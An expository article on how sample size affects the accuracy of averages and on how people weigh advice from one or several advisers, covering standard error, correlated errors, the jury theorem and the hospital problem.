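# Sample Size, Averages and Trust in Group Advice: What People Expect and What They Do

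## What a larger sample does to an average, and how the use of advice is measured

The average of several independent estimates is usually closer to the truth than a single estimate, and averaging more estimates usually brings it closer still. This applies when people take advice from more than one person, such as when three friends guess what a house will sell for or hundreds of diners rate a restaurant. Statisticians can work out how much more accurate a larger group's average should be, and psychologists have studied whether people without statistical training expect it to be more accurate and follow it more closely.

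Suppose you guess from a photograph that a stranger is 39, and then learn that another person guessed 34. You could keep your 39, adopt the 34 or settle somewhere in between. If 34 were instead the average guess of three people, it would probably be closer to the stranger's real age, because their errors would partly cancel. If everyone is equally good at guessing ages and nobody has conferred, your best estimate is 36.5 after hearing one person's guess, which is halfway to 34. After hearing the average of three, it is 35.25, which is three quarters of the way to 34 and more than a year lower.

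### Samples, averages and the standard error

A sample is a set of observations from a larger source, and the sample size, n, is the number of observations in it. Here the source is all the guesses people would make about this face, and the three guesses are a sample with n = 3. The mean, or average, is the sum of the observations divided by n. Two observations are independent when the error in one gives no information about the error in the other. If two friends discuss the photograph before answering, their guesses are not independent, because one friend's mistake can influence the other's guess.

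Single guesses scatter around the mean of their source. The standard deviation, σ, measures this scatter as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* (Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues, 2025), 177 people guessed the ages of faces in photographs, and their first guesses were, on average, about 7 years from the mean guess of an earlier group. A σ of 8 years is a reasonable round figure for the example.

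Variance is the square of the standard deviation, σ. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n independent guesses has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n gives the average and divides the variance by n², leaving σ²/n. The square root of this, σ/√n, is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the mean of the source.

| Number of guesses (n) | Standard error | With σ = 8 years | Chance that the average misses by more than 5 years |
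|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 8 years | 53% |
| 4 | σ/2 | 4 years | 21% |
| 16 | σ/4 | 2 years | 1% |
| 100 | σ/10 | 0.8 years | practically nil |

The last column assumes that errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve and centre on the true age. Because of the square root, each extra guess reduces the standard error by less than the one before. Adding three guesses to the first halves the standard error, and halving it again takes twelve more. For the three people in the opening case, the standard error is 4.6 years, compared with 8 for one person.

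*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) illustrates the standard error with blood-sugar readings from 36 people. The readings had a standard deviation of 30 units, so the standard error was 30/√36 = 5. Habibzadeh then imagined repeating the study 10,000 times with 36 new people each time. The 10,000 averages had a standard deviation of 5.01, almost the same as the 5 given by the formula. Statisticians call such a collection of averages a sampling distribution.

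The French mathematician Abraham de Moivre derived the square-root rule in 1730, and *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases in which people went wrong because they didn't know it. In one case, from 1150, officials checked the English coinage by weighing coins together, perhaps 100 at a time, and let the permitted error grow in proportion to the number of coins. The typical random error in the total weight of 100 coins is only ten times that of a single coin, so the allowance was far too generous. Someone at the mint could pick out the heavy coins, recast them at the proper weight and keep the extra gold.

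Small samples are also overrepresented at both ends of a ranking. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated, and so are the counties with the highest rates. In a county of 100 people, one death can move the rate from one extreme to the other. Wainer and Harris Zwerling found the same pattern among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools, where the smallest 3% accounted for 12% of the 50 best fifth-grade results and 18% of the 50 worst. Someone who looked only at the top 50 might conclude that small schools teach better.

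### The law of large numbers, and what Bernoulli thought everyone knew

The theorem people usually have in mind here is the law of large numbers, which concerns independent draws from one source with a finite mean. For any margin, however narrow, the probability that the sample's average lies outside that margin around the source's mean approaches zero as the sample size n grows without limit.

The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli proved the first version, which appeared in 1713, after his death. He worked with an urn in which 30 of every 50 cases count as successes, and asked how many draws would make it 1,000 times more probable that the observed share fell between 29/50 and 31/50 than outside. His answer was 25,550. (The standard error gives a far smaller number, about 6,500.)

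The law of large numbers does not establish that three advisers are better than one. It describes where a sequence ends up, and averages could get worse from n = 1 to n = 3 and still converge eventually. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1997), in *Intuitions About Sample Size*, object on this ground to the many psychologists who have described people as obeying or violating the law, since every experiment on the subject used finite samples. They justify preferring the larger sample with three other results. The simplest is the variance of a mean, σ²/n, which shrinks with each added observation. Chebyshev's inequality uses that variance to set an upper limit on the chance of a large miss. With σ = 8 years, the chance of missing by 5 years or more is at most 64% for four guesses and 16% for sixteen, whatever the distribution of the errors. The central limit theorem adds that for large n the averages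 approximately follow a normal curve, so the chance of a miss can be estimated, not just bounded.

Even so, a larger sample is not always better in every respect, and Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer acknowledge that statisticians can construct exceptions. Suppose people guess a child's age exactly right 60% of the time, one year too high 20% of the time and one year too low 20% of the time. One guess is exactly right with probability 0.6, but the average of two is exactly right with probability only 0.44. The variance still halves, from 0.4 to 0.2, because the average of two is rarely a full year out. The argument for larger groups is that their averages have smaller expected errors.

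Another limit, which matters more for advice, is that an average converges on the mean of its source, and that mean may differ from the truth. If people tend to guess that this stranger is three years younger than he is, the average of a hundred guesses will be about three years too low, and adding more advisers will not correct the error.

In a letter of 3 October 1703 to the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, which appears in their *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*, Bernoulli wrote that "even the stupidest man knows, by some instinct of nature", that more observations bring less danger of straying from the mark. He noted that people can count the ways in which two dice make seven, but not the ways in which a man of twenty might die before a man of sixty. He proposed to observe many such pairs of men instead. If the young man outlived the old one in 1,000 cases and failed to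 in 500, the first outcome was twice as probable.

Bernoulli thought the proof much harder than the instinct. Instinct does not settle whether certainty keeps rising as observations accumulate or levels off at some ceiling, and he found that there was no ceiling. Leibniz was unconvinced, since new diseases keep appearing and past deaths cannot determine the odds of future ones. Bernoulli replied that people would then have to make new observations. Their exchange shows that the theorem requires the source to stay the same while the sample grows, a condition that everyday reasoning tends to overlook.

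Bernoulli's remark about the stupidest man is a claim about psychology, and he gave no evidence for it. Two and a half centuries later, psychologists began to test what is best called sample-size intuition, the everyday expectation that an average of more observations is closer to the truth. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer use an older name, the "empirical law of large numbers", and stress that it is common sense and not a theorem. Some experiments seemed to support Bernoulli's claim and others to refute it, partly because they posed two different kinds of problem.

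### The experiment with a judge and an adviser

A test problem can show which sample a person trusts, but not what she does with advice. To study that, researchers mostly use a design called the judge-advisor system, which *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* traces to Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. One person, the judge, first answers a question with a number, such as the calories in a meal or the distance between two cities. The experimenter then shows her the estimate of someone else, the adviser, and she gives a final answer, which may be the same as her first.

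The experiment by Phillips and colleagues is close to the opening case. Each participant saw 24 faces, one at a time, and typed an age between 18 and 80. With the face still on the screen, a message repeated the guess, gave the advice and invited a revision. The researchers then calculated how much of the distance to the advice the participant had covered:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

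In the opening case the first estimate is 39 and the advice is 34. A judge who ends at 37 has a weight of (37 − 39)/(34 − 39) = 0.4. Staying at 39 gives 0, adopting 34 gives 1, and stopping halfway, at 36.5, gives 0.5. Going past the advice to 33 gives 1.2, and moving away from it to 40 gives −0.2.

The formula is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it becomes erratic when the two are very close. If they differ by one year, a judge who shifts two years toward the advice scores 2. Phillips and colleagues therefore removed the 2.6% of age trials on which the guess equaled the advice and the 0.6% with weights above 1.3 or below −1.3.

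The average weight on advice about age was 0.54, a little over halfway toward the advice. The advice was the mean guess of 154 earlier participants, but the researchers told the judges nothing about where it came from. The figure therefore describes how people treat a number of unknown origin and is not evidence of how they treat advice they know comes from a crowd.

Most judges move less than that. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. They found that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. A judge who started at 39 and moved 37% of the way would finish just above 37. Researchers call it egocentric discounting when people give their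 own estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants.

The design achieves this precision by leaving out much of how people take advice in ordinary life. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023), which covers 143 studies, reports that in the typical laboratory experiment the advisers are anonymous, the judge usually cannot choose whether to hear them, and each decision takes minutes. Researchers then often compare the final estimates with a benchmark such as equal weighting.

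An average weight on advice can conceal different behaviour. If ten judges start at 39 and are advised 34, a mean weight of 0.4 could come from all ten moving to 37, or from four adopting 34 and six ignoring it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies judges declined the advice more often than they compromised.

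The other complication is that asking judges for a first estimate may change how they use advice. Himmelstein and Budescu, in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, statistically inferred what judges would have guessed if asked. On a calorie task, judges who had not given a first estimate were more willing to consider advice and gave it more weight. So the standard design may understate how much people use advice when they aren't asked for an estimate first. This is less of a problem for comparing one adviser with three, since judges give a first estimate in both conditions.

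### Believing it and acting on it

Whether people understand that larger groups are more accurate involves three questions, and the answers can differ for the same person. The first is whether people expect a larger sample to be more reliable. Researchers test this with births, coin tosses and balls in urns, where nobody's opinion is at stake. The second is whether people expect the same of averaged opinions. Someone with sound intuitions about urns may still think of a group's average as a compromise between those who are right and those who are wrong, and see no reason why it should improve as the group grows. The third is whether people act on what they believe. A judge may grant that three advisers are more accurate than one and yet move her estimate hardly further toward three than toward one, perhaps because she knows her own reasons but not theirs.

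The last two questions need separate measurements, and the four studies in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds* include both. Participants rated the accuracy of groups of different sizes and revised estimates after receiving advice. They rated larger groups as more accurate, and the difference was greater when group size was salient.

To find out whether the number of advisers changes behaviour, an experimenter has to vary the number and compare the weights. In *Why Do We Follow Multiple Advisors' Advice More Than One Advisor's*, Bengelsdorf, Treffenstädt and Schulz-Hardt compared one adviser's estimate with the combined estimate of three over a series of numerical tasks, the same contrast as in the opening case. A judge who starts at 39 and ends at 37 after hearing one adviser, but at 36.5 after hearing three, has raised the weight she gives to advice from 0.4 to 0.5. She has responded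 to the size of the group, but mathematically the weight should have risen from 0.5 to 0.75.

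## How much weight a group's average deserves

The weights of 0.5 for one adviser and 0.75 for three come from a short calculation. Call the judge's first estimate x and the average of her n advisers a. Her final estimate is (1 − w)x + wa, where w is her weight on advice. Assume that all n + 1 people are equally accurate, so that each person's error has the same variance σ². Assume also that nobody tends to guess too high or too low, and that all the errors are independent. The advisers' average then has variance σ²/n, and the final estimate has variance

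V(w) = (1 − w)²σ² + w²σ²/n

Raising w shrinks the first term, which comes from the judge's own error, and enlarges the second, which comes from the advisers' errors. V is smallest where its slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)σ² + 2wσ²/n = 0, which gives w = n/(n + 1)

The benchmark weight counts everybody's estimate equally. With three advisers there are four estimates, including the judge's, so the advisers' average deserves three quarters of the weight. With n advisers, the variance of the combined estimate at this weight is σ²/(n + 1), the same as for a plain average of n + 1 people.

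Because nobody is biased, minimising the variance also minimises the expected squared error. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, also judge crowds by expected squared error, because its results hold for any shape of distribution. They add that another measure, such as the average absolute error, can change the conclusions.

The table applies the benchmark to the photograph, with a first estimate of 39, advice of 34 and σ = 8 years. The typical error is the square root of the variance. The last column assumes a judge who always moves 40% of the way to the advice, no matter how many people it comes from.

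| Advisers (n) | Benchmark weight | Final estimate | Typical error at the benchmark | Typical error at a fixed weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 36.50 | 5.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 0.67 | 35.67 | 4.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 3 | 0.75 | 35.25 | 4.0 years | 5.1 years |
| 8 | 0.89 | 34.56 | 2.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 100 | 0.99 | 34.05 | 0.8 years | 4.8 years |

The benchmark weight rises most over the first few advisers, by 0.25 between one and three but only 0.10 between eight and a hundred. Each extra person also adds less accuracy. Jack Soll, in the Fuqua School of Business's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, describes asking students for the value of the nickels that would fit in a 1.5-litre water bottle. One student's guess missed by $45 on average, the average of two by $35 and the average of three by $30. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources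 to Revise and Improve Judgments*, observe that editors usually ask two or three reviewers about a manuscript, and wonder whether this only saves effort or whether experience has taught people that a few opinions are nearly enough.

A judge who always gives advice a weight of 0.4 loses almost no accuracy with one adviser, but she misses most of the improvement a large group could give her. She keeps 60% of her own error, so her error here can't fall below 4.8 years, however many advisers she has.

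### Bracketing

Simple arithmetic also shows why averages help. Suppose two people estimate a quantity at 40 and 60, and the truth is 55. Their errors are 15 and 5, or 10 on average, but the average of their estimates, 50, misses by only 5. The errors partly cancel because the estimates bracket the truth, meaning that one is too low and the other too high. If the truth is 70, both estimates are too low. They miss by 30 and 10, and their average misses by 20, which is the same as the average of their errors.

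*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* gives the general rule that averaging must beat the average judge if two judges' estimates ever fall on different sides of the truth. The rule covers every convex measure of error, meaning one on which each further unit of error counts at least as much as the last. On absolute error, averaging cannot do worse than the average judge even when the truth lies outside the estimates. On squared error, it does better whenever the estimates differ. Suppose the estimates are 40 and 60. If the truth is 70, the judges' squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500, while the squared error of the average estimate is 400. If the truth is 55, the judges' squared errors average 125, and the average estimate's is 25. The gain is 100 both times because it depends only on how far apart the two estimates are.

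A judge deciding whether to take advice faces a harder comparison, because she wants to beat her own estimate rather than the typical one. If she is the person who said 60 and the truth is 55, moving to 50 leaves her just as far off. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) worked out in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* that averaging with an adviser on the opposite side of the truth improves the judge's estimate if the adviser is less than three times as far from the truth as she is. If the adviser is on the same side, averaging helps only when the adviser is closer to the truth than she is.

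Herzog and Hertwig also measured how often bracketing happens. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, and paired each student's estimates with those of another. Only 17.6% of the pairs bracketed the true date. If errors were independent and equally likely to fall on either side, half would have done so. The rate would be 17.6% if about nine students in ten erred in the same direction on every question. People who answer the same question therefore make many of the same mistakes, though averaging with the other student still reduced the error by about 7%.

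### Errors that advisers share

Shared mistakes change both the accuracy of a group and the weight it deserves. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two advisers, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The variance of the advisers' average is then

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second part shrinks as advisers join and the first part does not. If the judge's own error is unrelated to theirs, putting this variance in place of σ²/n in the earlier calculation gives a best weight of

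w = 1/(1 + ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Four independent advisers deserve a weight of 0.80. If their errors correlate at 0.5, they deserve 0.62.

One way to weigh a group's average is to convert the group into an equivalent number of independent people. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), which models hiring committees and review panels, does this with the formula n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Four advisers with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, so their average again deserves a weight of 1.6/2.6, or about 0.62. In Arbuzov's example, twelve evaluators trained together and their biases correlate at 0.9, so the panel removes bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators. An outside judge whose errors were otherwise comparable should give the panel's average a weight of about 0.52, compared with 0.92 for twelve independent advisers.

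A group's average is never worth more than the average of 1/ρ independent people, however large the group, where ρ is the correlation between members' errors. That limit is two people when ρ = 0.5 and ten when ρ = 0.1. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for estimation errors with a joint normal distribution and found that dependence can make the value of each additional source fall very fast.

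The result is different if the judge shares the correlation too. Suppose that the photograph is flattering, so that everyone who looks at it, including the judge, tends to guess too young. Her error then correlates with each adviser's just as theirs do with one another, and the variance of her final estimate is

σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)[(1 − w)² + w²/n]

The first term does not contain w, so the shared part of the error stays in her final estimate whatever weight she chooses. The bracketed term is the same as in the original calculation, so the best weight is still n/(n + 1).

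| Four advisers, σ = 8 years | Best weight | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 0.80 | 3.6 years |
| Advisers' errors correlate at 0.5, judge's error unrelated | 0.62 | 5.0 years |
| Everyone's errors correlate at 0.5, including the judge's | 0.80 | 6.2 years |

A judge therefore has a reason to give her advisers' average less than the benchmark weight when they have influenced one another but not her, because her own estimate is then the only independent one. If she and her advisers all read the same misleading source, giving their average less weight does not help. She should give it the full benchmark weight but expect it to be less accurate. Later experiments test whether people notice such differences.

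Researchers have disagreed over how much weight a group's estimate deserves when its members have talked. Minson and Mueller (2013) ran an experiment in which some advice came from individuals and some from pairs. Critics argued that a pair's estimate contains two opinions, so a single judge should give it a weight of two thirds. Minson and Mueller replied that the members of each pair had talked before either of them settled on a number. The pairs' joint estimates missed by 40.4 percentage points on average, compared with 34.4 for the plain average of two people who had worked separately. To reach the correct answer, individual judges would have had to give the pairs a weight of 47.1%. This was not reliably different from half, so by that measure the advice of two people who had conferred was worth about as much as one person's.

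Errors can also correlate negatively, so that one adviser tends to be too high when another is too low. The group's average then deserves more weight than the average of the same number of independent advisers. Two advisers whose errors correlate at −0.5 deserve a weight of 0.80, as much as four independent ones. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that the best person to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from those already in it, and that a less skilled member is sometimes a better addition than a more skilled one.

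A shared bias works much like a positive correlation between errors, because averaging cannot remove it. Suppose people guess 6 units too low on average, and their individual errors scatter around that with a standard deviation of 12. The typical error of an average of n estimates is then √(6² + 12²/n).

| Estimates in the average | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 13.4 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.1 |

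The first three extra people remove almost five units of error, and the next ninety-six remove less than two and a half. The error then levels off near 6.

The best weight again depends on the judge. If she has the same bias as the advisers, it stays at n/(n + 1), because the bias ends up in her final estimate whatever weight she uses. If only the advisers have the bias, and she can't correct for it because she doesn't know its direction, the best weight on four advisers falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Even with a million advisers, it is at most 0.80.

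A biased crowd's average can still be more accurate than its members' individual predictions. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the information people received about sports bets made their predictions more biased. The crowd's average was not especially accurate, but it improved on individual predictions in every condition.

### Telling discounting apart from insensitivity to number

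The other assumption to relax is that the judge and her advisers are equally good. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, calculated the best weight when they are not. For one adviser it is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the judge's variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1, the advice deserves 75%. For n advisers of the same quality, the best weight becomes

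w = kn/(kn + 1)

where k is the judge's error variance divided by one adviser's. In other words, k is how much one adviser counts relative to the judge herself. In the example k is 3, and with equally good people it is 1, which gives back n/(n + 1).

People rarely know exactly how their accuracy compares with an adviser's, and Bednarik and Schultze examined what happens when they get it wrong. A judge who thinks herself three times as accurate as an equally good adviser will give the advice a weight of 0.25. This cuts her error variance to 62.5% of what it was, compared with 50% under equal weighting, so she keeps most of the benefit. But equal weighting makes the judge's estimate worse, on average, once the adviser's error variance is more than three times hers.

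Differences in skill can also make a smaller group more accurate than a larger one. According to the Fuqua School of Business, Soll and two colleagues ranked professional economic forecasters by accuracy over the previous five quarters. The average of the ten best was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd, and adding more forecasters made it worse. Someone who knows the advisers' records therefore has good reason not to assume that every added adviser improves the average.

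The formula with k also describes a judge who trusts herself more than she should. If her advisers are as good as she is but she gives each of their opinions half the weight of her own, she will behave as though k were 0.5. Her weights then follow a discounted benchmark, which is lower than n/(n + 1) at every group size. This benchmark makes it possible to distinguish egocentric discounting from insensitivity to number, a similar-looking failing in which the judge gives three advisers hardly more weight than one.

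The separation is easiest to see when the weight is expressed as odds, w/(1 − w), which is the weight on the advice divided by the weight on the judge's own estimate. Under the discounted benchmark the odds equal kn, so they should triple when the number of advisers goes from one to three, whatever k is.

| How much one adviser counts (k) | Weight on one adviser | Weight on three advisers | Odds for one and for three |
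|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 2 and 6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

The judge who gave one adviser's guess about the photograph a weight of 0.4, and the average of three a weight of 0.5, multiplied her odds by only 1.5, from 0.67 to 1. She discounts her advisers, since 0.4 is below 0.5. But a judge who discounted them equally and took full account of their number would have given three advisers a weight of 0.67 and ended near 35.7. The rest of the shortfall is due to insensitivity to the number of advisers. Likewise, judges who moved 37% of the way for one adviser, the average that Bailey and colleagues found for neutrally described advice, should move about 64% of the way for three.

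Many studies instead subtract the benchmark from the observed weight. *Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016), which credits the n/(n + 1) rule to *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds*, does this for experiments where people could look at up to 20 other estimates of the calories in a dish. Someone who looks at nine estimates should give their average a weight of 0.9, so if she gives it 0.6, she falls short by 0.3. This difference mixes the two failings. A judge with k = 0.25 who responds perfectly to the number of advisers falls short by 0.30 with one adviser, 0.33 with two and 0.21 with nine. Her shortfall grows and then shrinks, although k stays the same.

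The odds test also has a weakness, because it assumes that the advisers' errors are independent. If the judge believes that their errors correlate at 0.5 with one another and not with her own, three advisers are worth 1.5 independent ones to her, and her odds should rise by a factor of 1.5. The judge in the example might therefore be insensitive to the number of advisers, or she might suspect that they think alike. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if it makes clear where the estimates come from.

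Averaging over people causes another problem. Suppose half the judges in a study have k = 1, the other half have k = 0.1, and all of them respond perfectly to number. The mean weight is 0.30 for one adviser and 0.49 for three, so the odds of those means rise by a factor of only 2.3, although each judge's odds triple. The factor should fall somewhat short of three in any group of people who differ in how much they trust advice. Odds also can't be calculated for a judge who adopts the advice completely, because her weight on her own estimate is zero.

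### Votes and the Condorcet jury theorem

Advice often comes as a vote, for example when friends say whether a restaurant is worth the trip. The benchmark weight does not apply directly to votes, because there is nothing to average and no distance to move along. The classic result for votes is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter independently picks the correct option with the same probability p, and the majority decides.

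If p is 0.6, all three members of a group of three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. This rises to 0.683 for a group of five and about 0.98 for a group of 101. In general, if p is above one half, adding voters two at a time to keep the number odd makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches 1. With p at 0.51, it takes about 10,000 voters to reach 0.98. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

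*Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, separates two conclusions that people tend to treat as one: that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and that huge groups are practically infallible. Neither is safe when the theorems' conditions fail. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, but all copy a single opinion half the time and vote independently the other half, the majority is right 62.4% of the time instead of 64.8%. If one voter is right 90% of the time and is joined by two who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so she would do better alone.

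Dietrich and Spiekermann also argue that the two main conditions, independence and competence, are in tension. If all the voters have read the same report, their votes may be independent given its content, since each person makes her own mistakes in reading it. But if the report is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

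## Test problems about sample size

Psychologists have tested people's intuitions about sample size mostly with short word problems. The best known is the hospital problem, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of the Hebrew University gave to American students.

### The hospital problem

Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, described a town with two hospitals. The larger delivers about 45 babies a day and the smaller about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the exact share varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of its newborns are boys. Does the larger hospital record more such days, does the smaller, or do they record about the same number?

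The answer is the smaller hospital. If each boy counts as 1 and each girl as 0, the share of boys is an average, so its standard error is larger at the smaller hospital. A share of 60% is 10 percentage points above one half, which is less than one standard error at the smaller hospital and 1.3 standard errors at the larger one. The binomial distribution gives the exact chances.

| | Smaller hospital (15 births) | Larger hospital (45 births) |
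|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the share of boys | 12.9 points | 7.5 points |
| Boys needed to exceed 60% | 10 | 28 |
| Chance of this on any one day | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| Expected number of such days in a year | 55 | 25 |

The participants were 97 Stanford undergraduates with no background in probability or statistics, who could earn an extra dollar for a correct answer. Of the 50 who saw this version, 10 chose the smaller hospital, 12 chose the larger and 28 said "about the same". The others had to say which hospital recorded more days with less than 60% boys. For that question, the right answer is the larger hospital, with about 323 days against 254, but "about the same" was again the most common answer, with 25 students choosing it.

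The students also answered two similar problems. In one, an investigator calculates the average word length on every page of a book, and another does the same for the first line of every page. The average for the whole book is four letters. Lines are smaller samples, so more of them should have an average of six or more. Among students who saw this version, 21 chose the lines, 8 the pages and 20 neither. In the reversed version, the pages were the correct answer, but 15 students still chose the lines and only 10 chose the pages. The good result in the first version was therefore partly due to a preference for lines, regardless of whether they were the correct answer.

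In the other problem, one team measures three men a day and records the height of the middle man, while a second team measures one man a day. The average man is 5 ft 10 in. The students had to say which team records a height above 5 ft 11 in on more days. The middle man of three is that tall only if at least two of the three are. If 35% of men are taller than 5 ft 11 in, this happens on 28% of days, compared with 35% for the team measuring one man, so that team records more such days. Eighteen of 48 students answered correctly, and 23 expected no difference.

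### Representativeness and the law of small numbers

Kahneman and Tversky explained these answers with a rule of thumb they named representativeness. People who use it judge a sample probable if it resembles the population it comes from and looks like the product of the process that generated it. A day with 60% boys differs from the expected half by the same amount at either hospital. The number of births is not a property of the population, so it does not affect the resemblance, and such a day seems equally likely at both hospitals.

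They found the same tendency in problems where sample size was constant. They told Israeli high-school students that 72 families in a city had six children in the birth order girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl, and asked how many had the order boy, girl, boy, boy, boy, boy. The two orders are about equally likely, but 75 of 92 students estimated fewer than 72, and the median estimate was 30. A family with five boys and one girl seems unlike a population that is half girls. The students also judged three boys followed by three girls to be less likely than a mixed order with the same totals, presumably because it looked less random.

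Representativeness explains well why "about the same" is a popular answer, but it is loosely defined. Kahneman and Tversky compared it to perceptual similarity, which is easier to judge than to define. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer objected that in problems about sample size it means little more than how similar a sample's average is to the population's. Representativeness does not explain why people would pay attention to sample size in one problem and ignore it in another.

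Kahneman and Tversky had already found in 1971 that experts make a related mistake. They asked psychologists at two professional meetings to imagine an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result, one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The psychologists then estimated how likely a second group of 10 people was to give a significant result on its own. Their median answer was 85%.

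The true probability that the second result will be significant is slightly under one half. The imagined first result was 2.23 standard errors from zero. Halving the sample multiplies the standard error by √2, so if the true effect equals the observed one, the second result should be about 2.23/√2 = 1.58 standard errors from zero, just below the test's threshold of 1.645. The psychologists thought a group of 10 would very probably reproduce the findings from 20.

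Kahneman and Tversky called this mistake the belief in the law of small numbers, meaning the belief that "the law of large numbers applies to small numbers as well". People who hold this belief expect every small sample to look like its population. As a result, researchers plan studies that are too small, and people take percentages seriously without asking how many cases they are based on. Kahneman and Tversky also noticed the opposite mistake in a politician who complained that the cost-of-living index covered only a large sample of the population, and, "Worse yet-a random sample."

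### Studies in which people use sample size

Other researchers were finding that people do respond to sample size. Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, who studied children's reasoning in Geneva, used a box in which balls dropped through a funnel fell at random into one of two compartments. From about the age of 11 or 12, children understood that a large number of balls was more likely than a small number to split nearly evenly. Piaget and Inhelder concluded that children that age grasp the law of large numbers.

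Richard Nisbett and three colleagues (1983) asked when people are willing to generalise from a few cases. They told participants about an unfamiliar island and described one, three or twenty examples of something found there, such as a bird called the shreeble or a member of the Barratos people. Participants estimated how many of the whole kind shared a property of the examples. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer calculated how strongly the estimates depended on the number of examples, and found a correlation of 0.52 for obesity among the Barratos and 0.23 for the colour of shreebles. When people believed a property was uniform within a kind, their estimates were near the maximum regardless of the number of examples.

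This is reasonable. One example is enough when members of a kind hardly differ, but it gives little information about the rest when they vary a lot, as people's weights do.

Familiarity with a subject also seems to help. In another part of the same research, participants chose among five explanations for why people who do very well at a try-out are often less impressive later. One explanation was that a try-out is a small sample of someone's performance. In two versions of the problem, 56% and 59% of people with experience of the activity chose it, compared with 35% and 29% of people without. Choosing at random would give 20%.

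In 1985, Jonathan Evans and Paul Pollard showed adults samples of IQ scores and asked them to judge the odds that the population each sample came from had an average above or below 100. Participants were more confident with larger samples (a correlation of 0.52), but only when they saw the scores as blocks of numbers. When they saw bar graphs, sample size made no difference. Evans and Pollard nevertheless concluded that their participants "did quite well as intuitive statisticians", since their judgements generally moved in the direction that statistical theory requires.

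### One sample or many

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer argued that the two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions because they asked different kinds of question. The hospital problem is about a sampling distribution, because it concerns how widely the averages of 365 daily samples from each hospital scatter. Piaget and Inhelder asked how close a single collection of balls would come to an even split.

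Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer think people's intuition about sample size is enough to answer a question about one sample directly. It is not enough for the hospital problem, which requires knowing how the spread of many averages depends on the size of each sample.

They illustrate the difference with two versions of the hospital problem that Evans and Dusoir used in 1977. The first was the original, with its count of days over a year. In the second, participants had to say which hospital was more likely to find, on a single day, that more than 60% of its babies were boys. Someone who expects the larger hospital to be closer to 50% on a given day can infer that a departure from 50% is more likely at the smaller one.

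Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer then collected the published studies in which participants chose between a larger sample, a smaller sample and no difference. They counted each separate group of participants as a study, which gave 35 studies from eight articles.

| | Questions about many samples | Questions about one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital version | Days in a year with more than 60% boys | More than 60% boys on one day |
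| Number of studies | 29 | 6 |
| Median share of correct answers | 33% | 76% |
| Range | 7% to 59% | 56% to 87% |

The two ranges hardly overlap. Of the researchers whose results they collected, only Sedlmeier himself had set out to compare the two kinds of question. In a 1994 experiment, his participants got 32% and 75% right, almost exactly the two medians.

They also gathered another 35 studies about single samples, in which participants did something other than choose among three options. In some, people rated their confidence in an estimate from a sample of cards or poker chips. In others, they rated grocery stores after seeing different numbers of prices. Participants largely neglected sample size in only 4 of the 35. Where Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer could calculate the strength of the effect, the median was 0.43 on a scale like that of a correlation, which is medium to large by the usual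 conventions.

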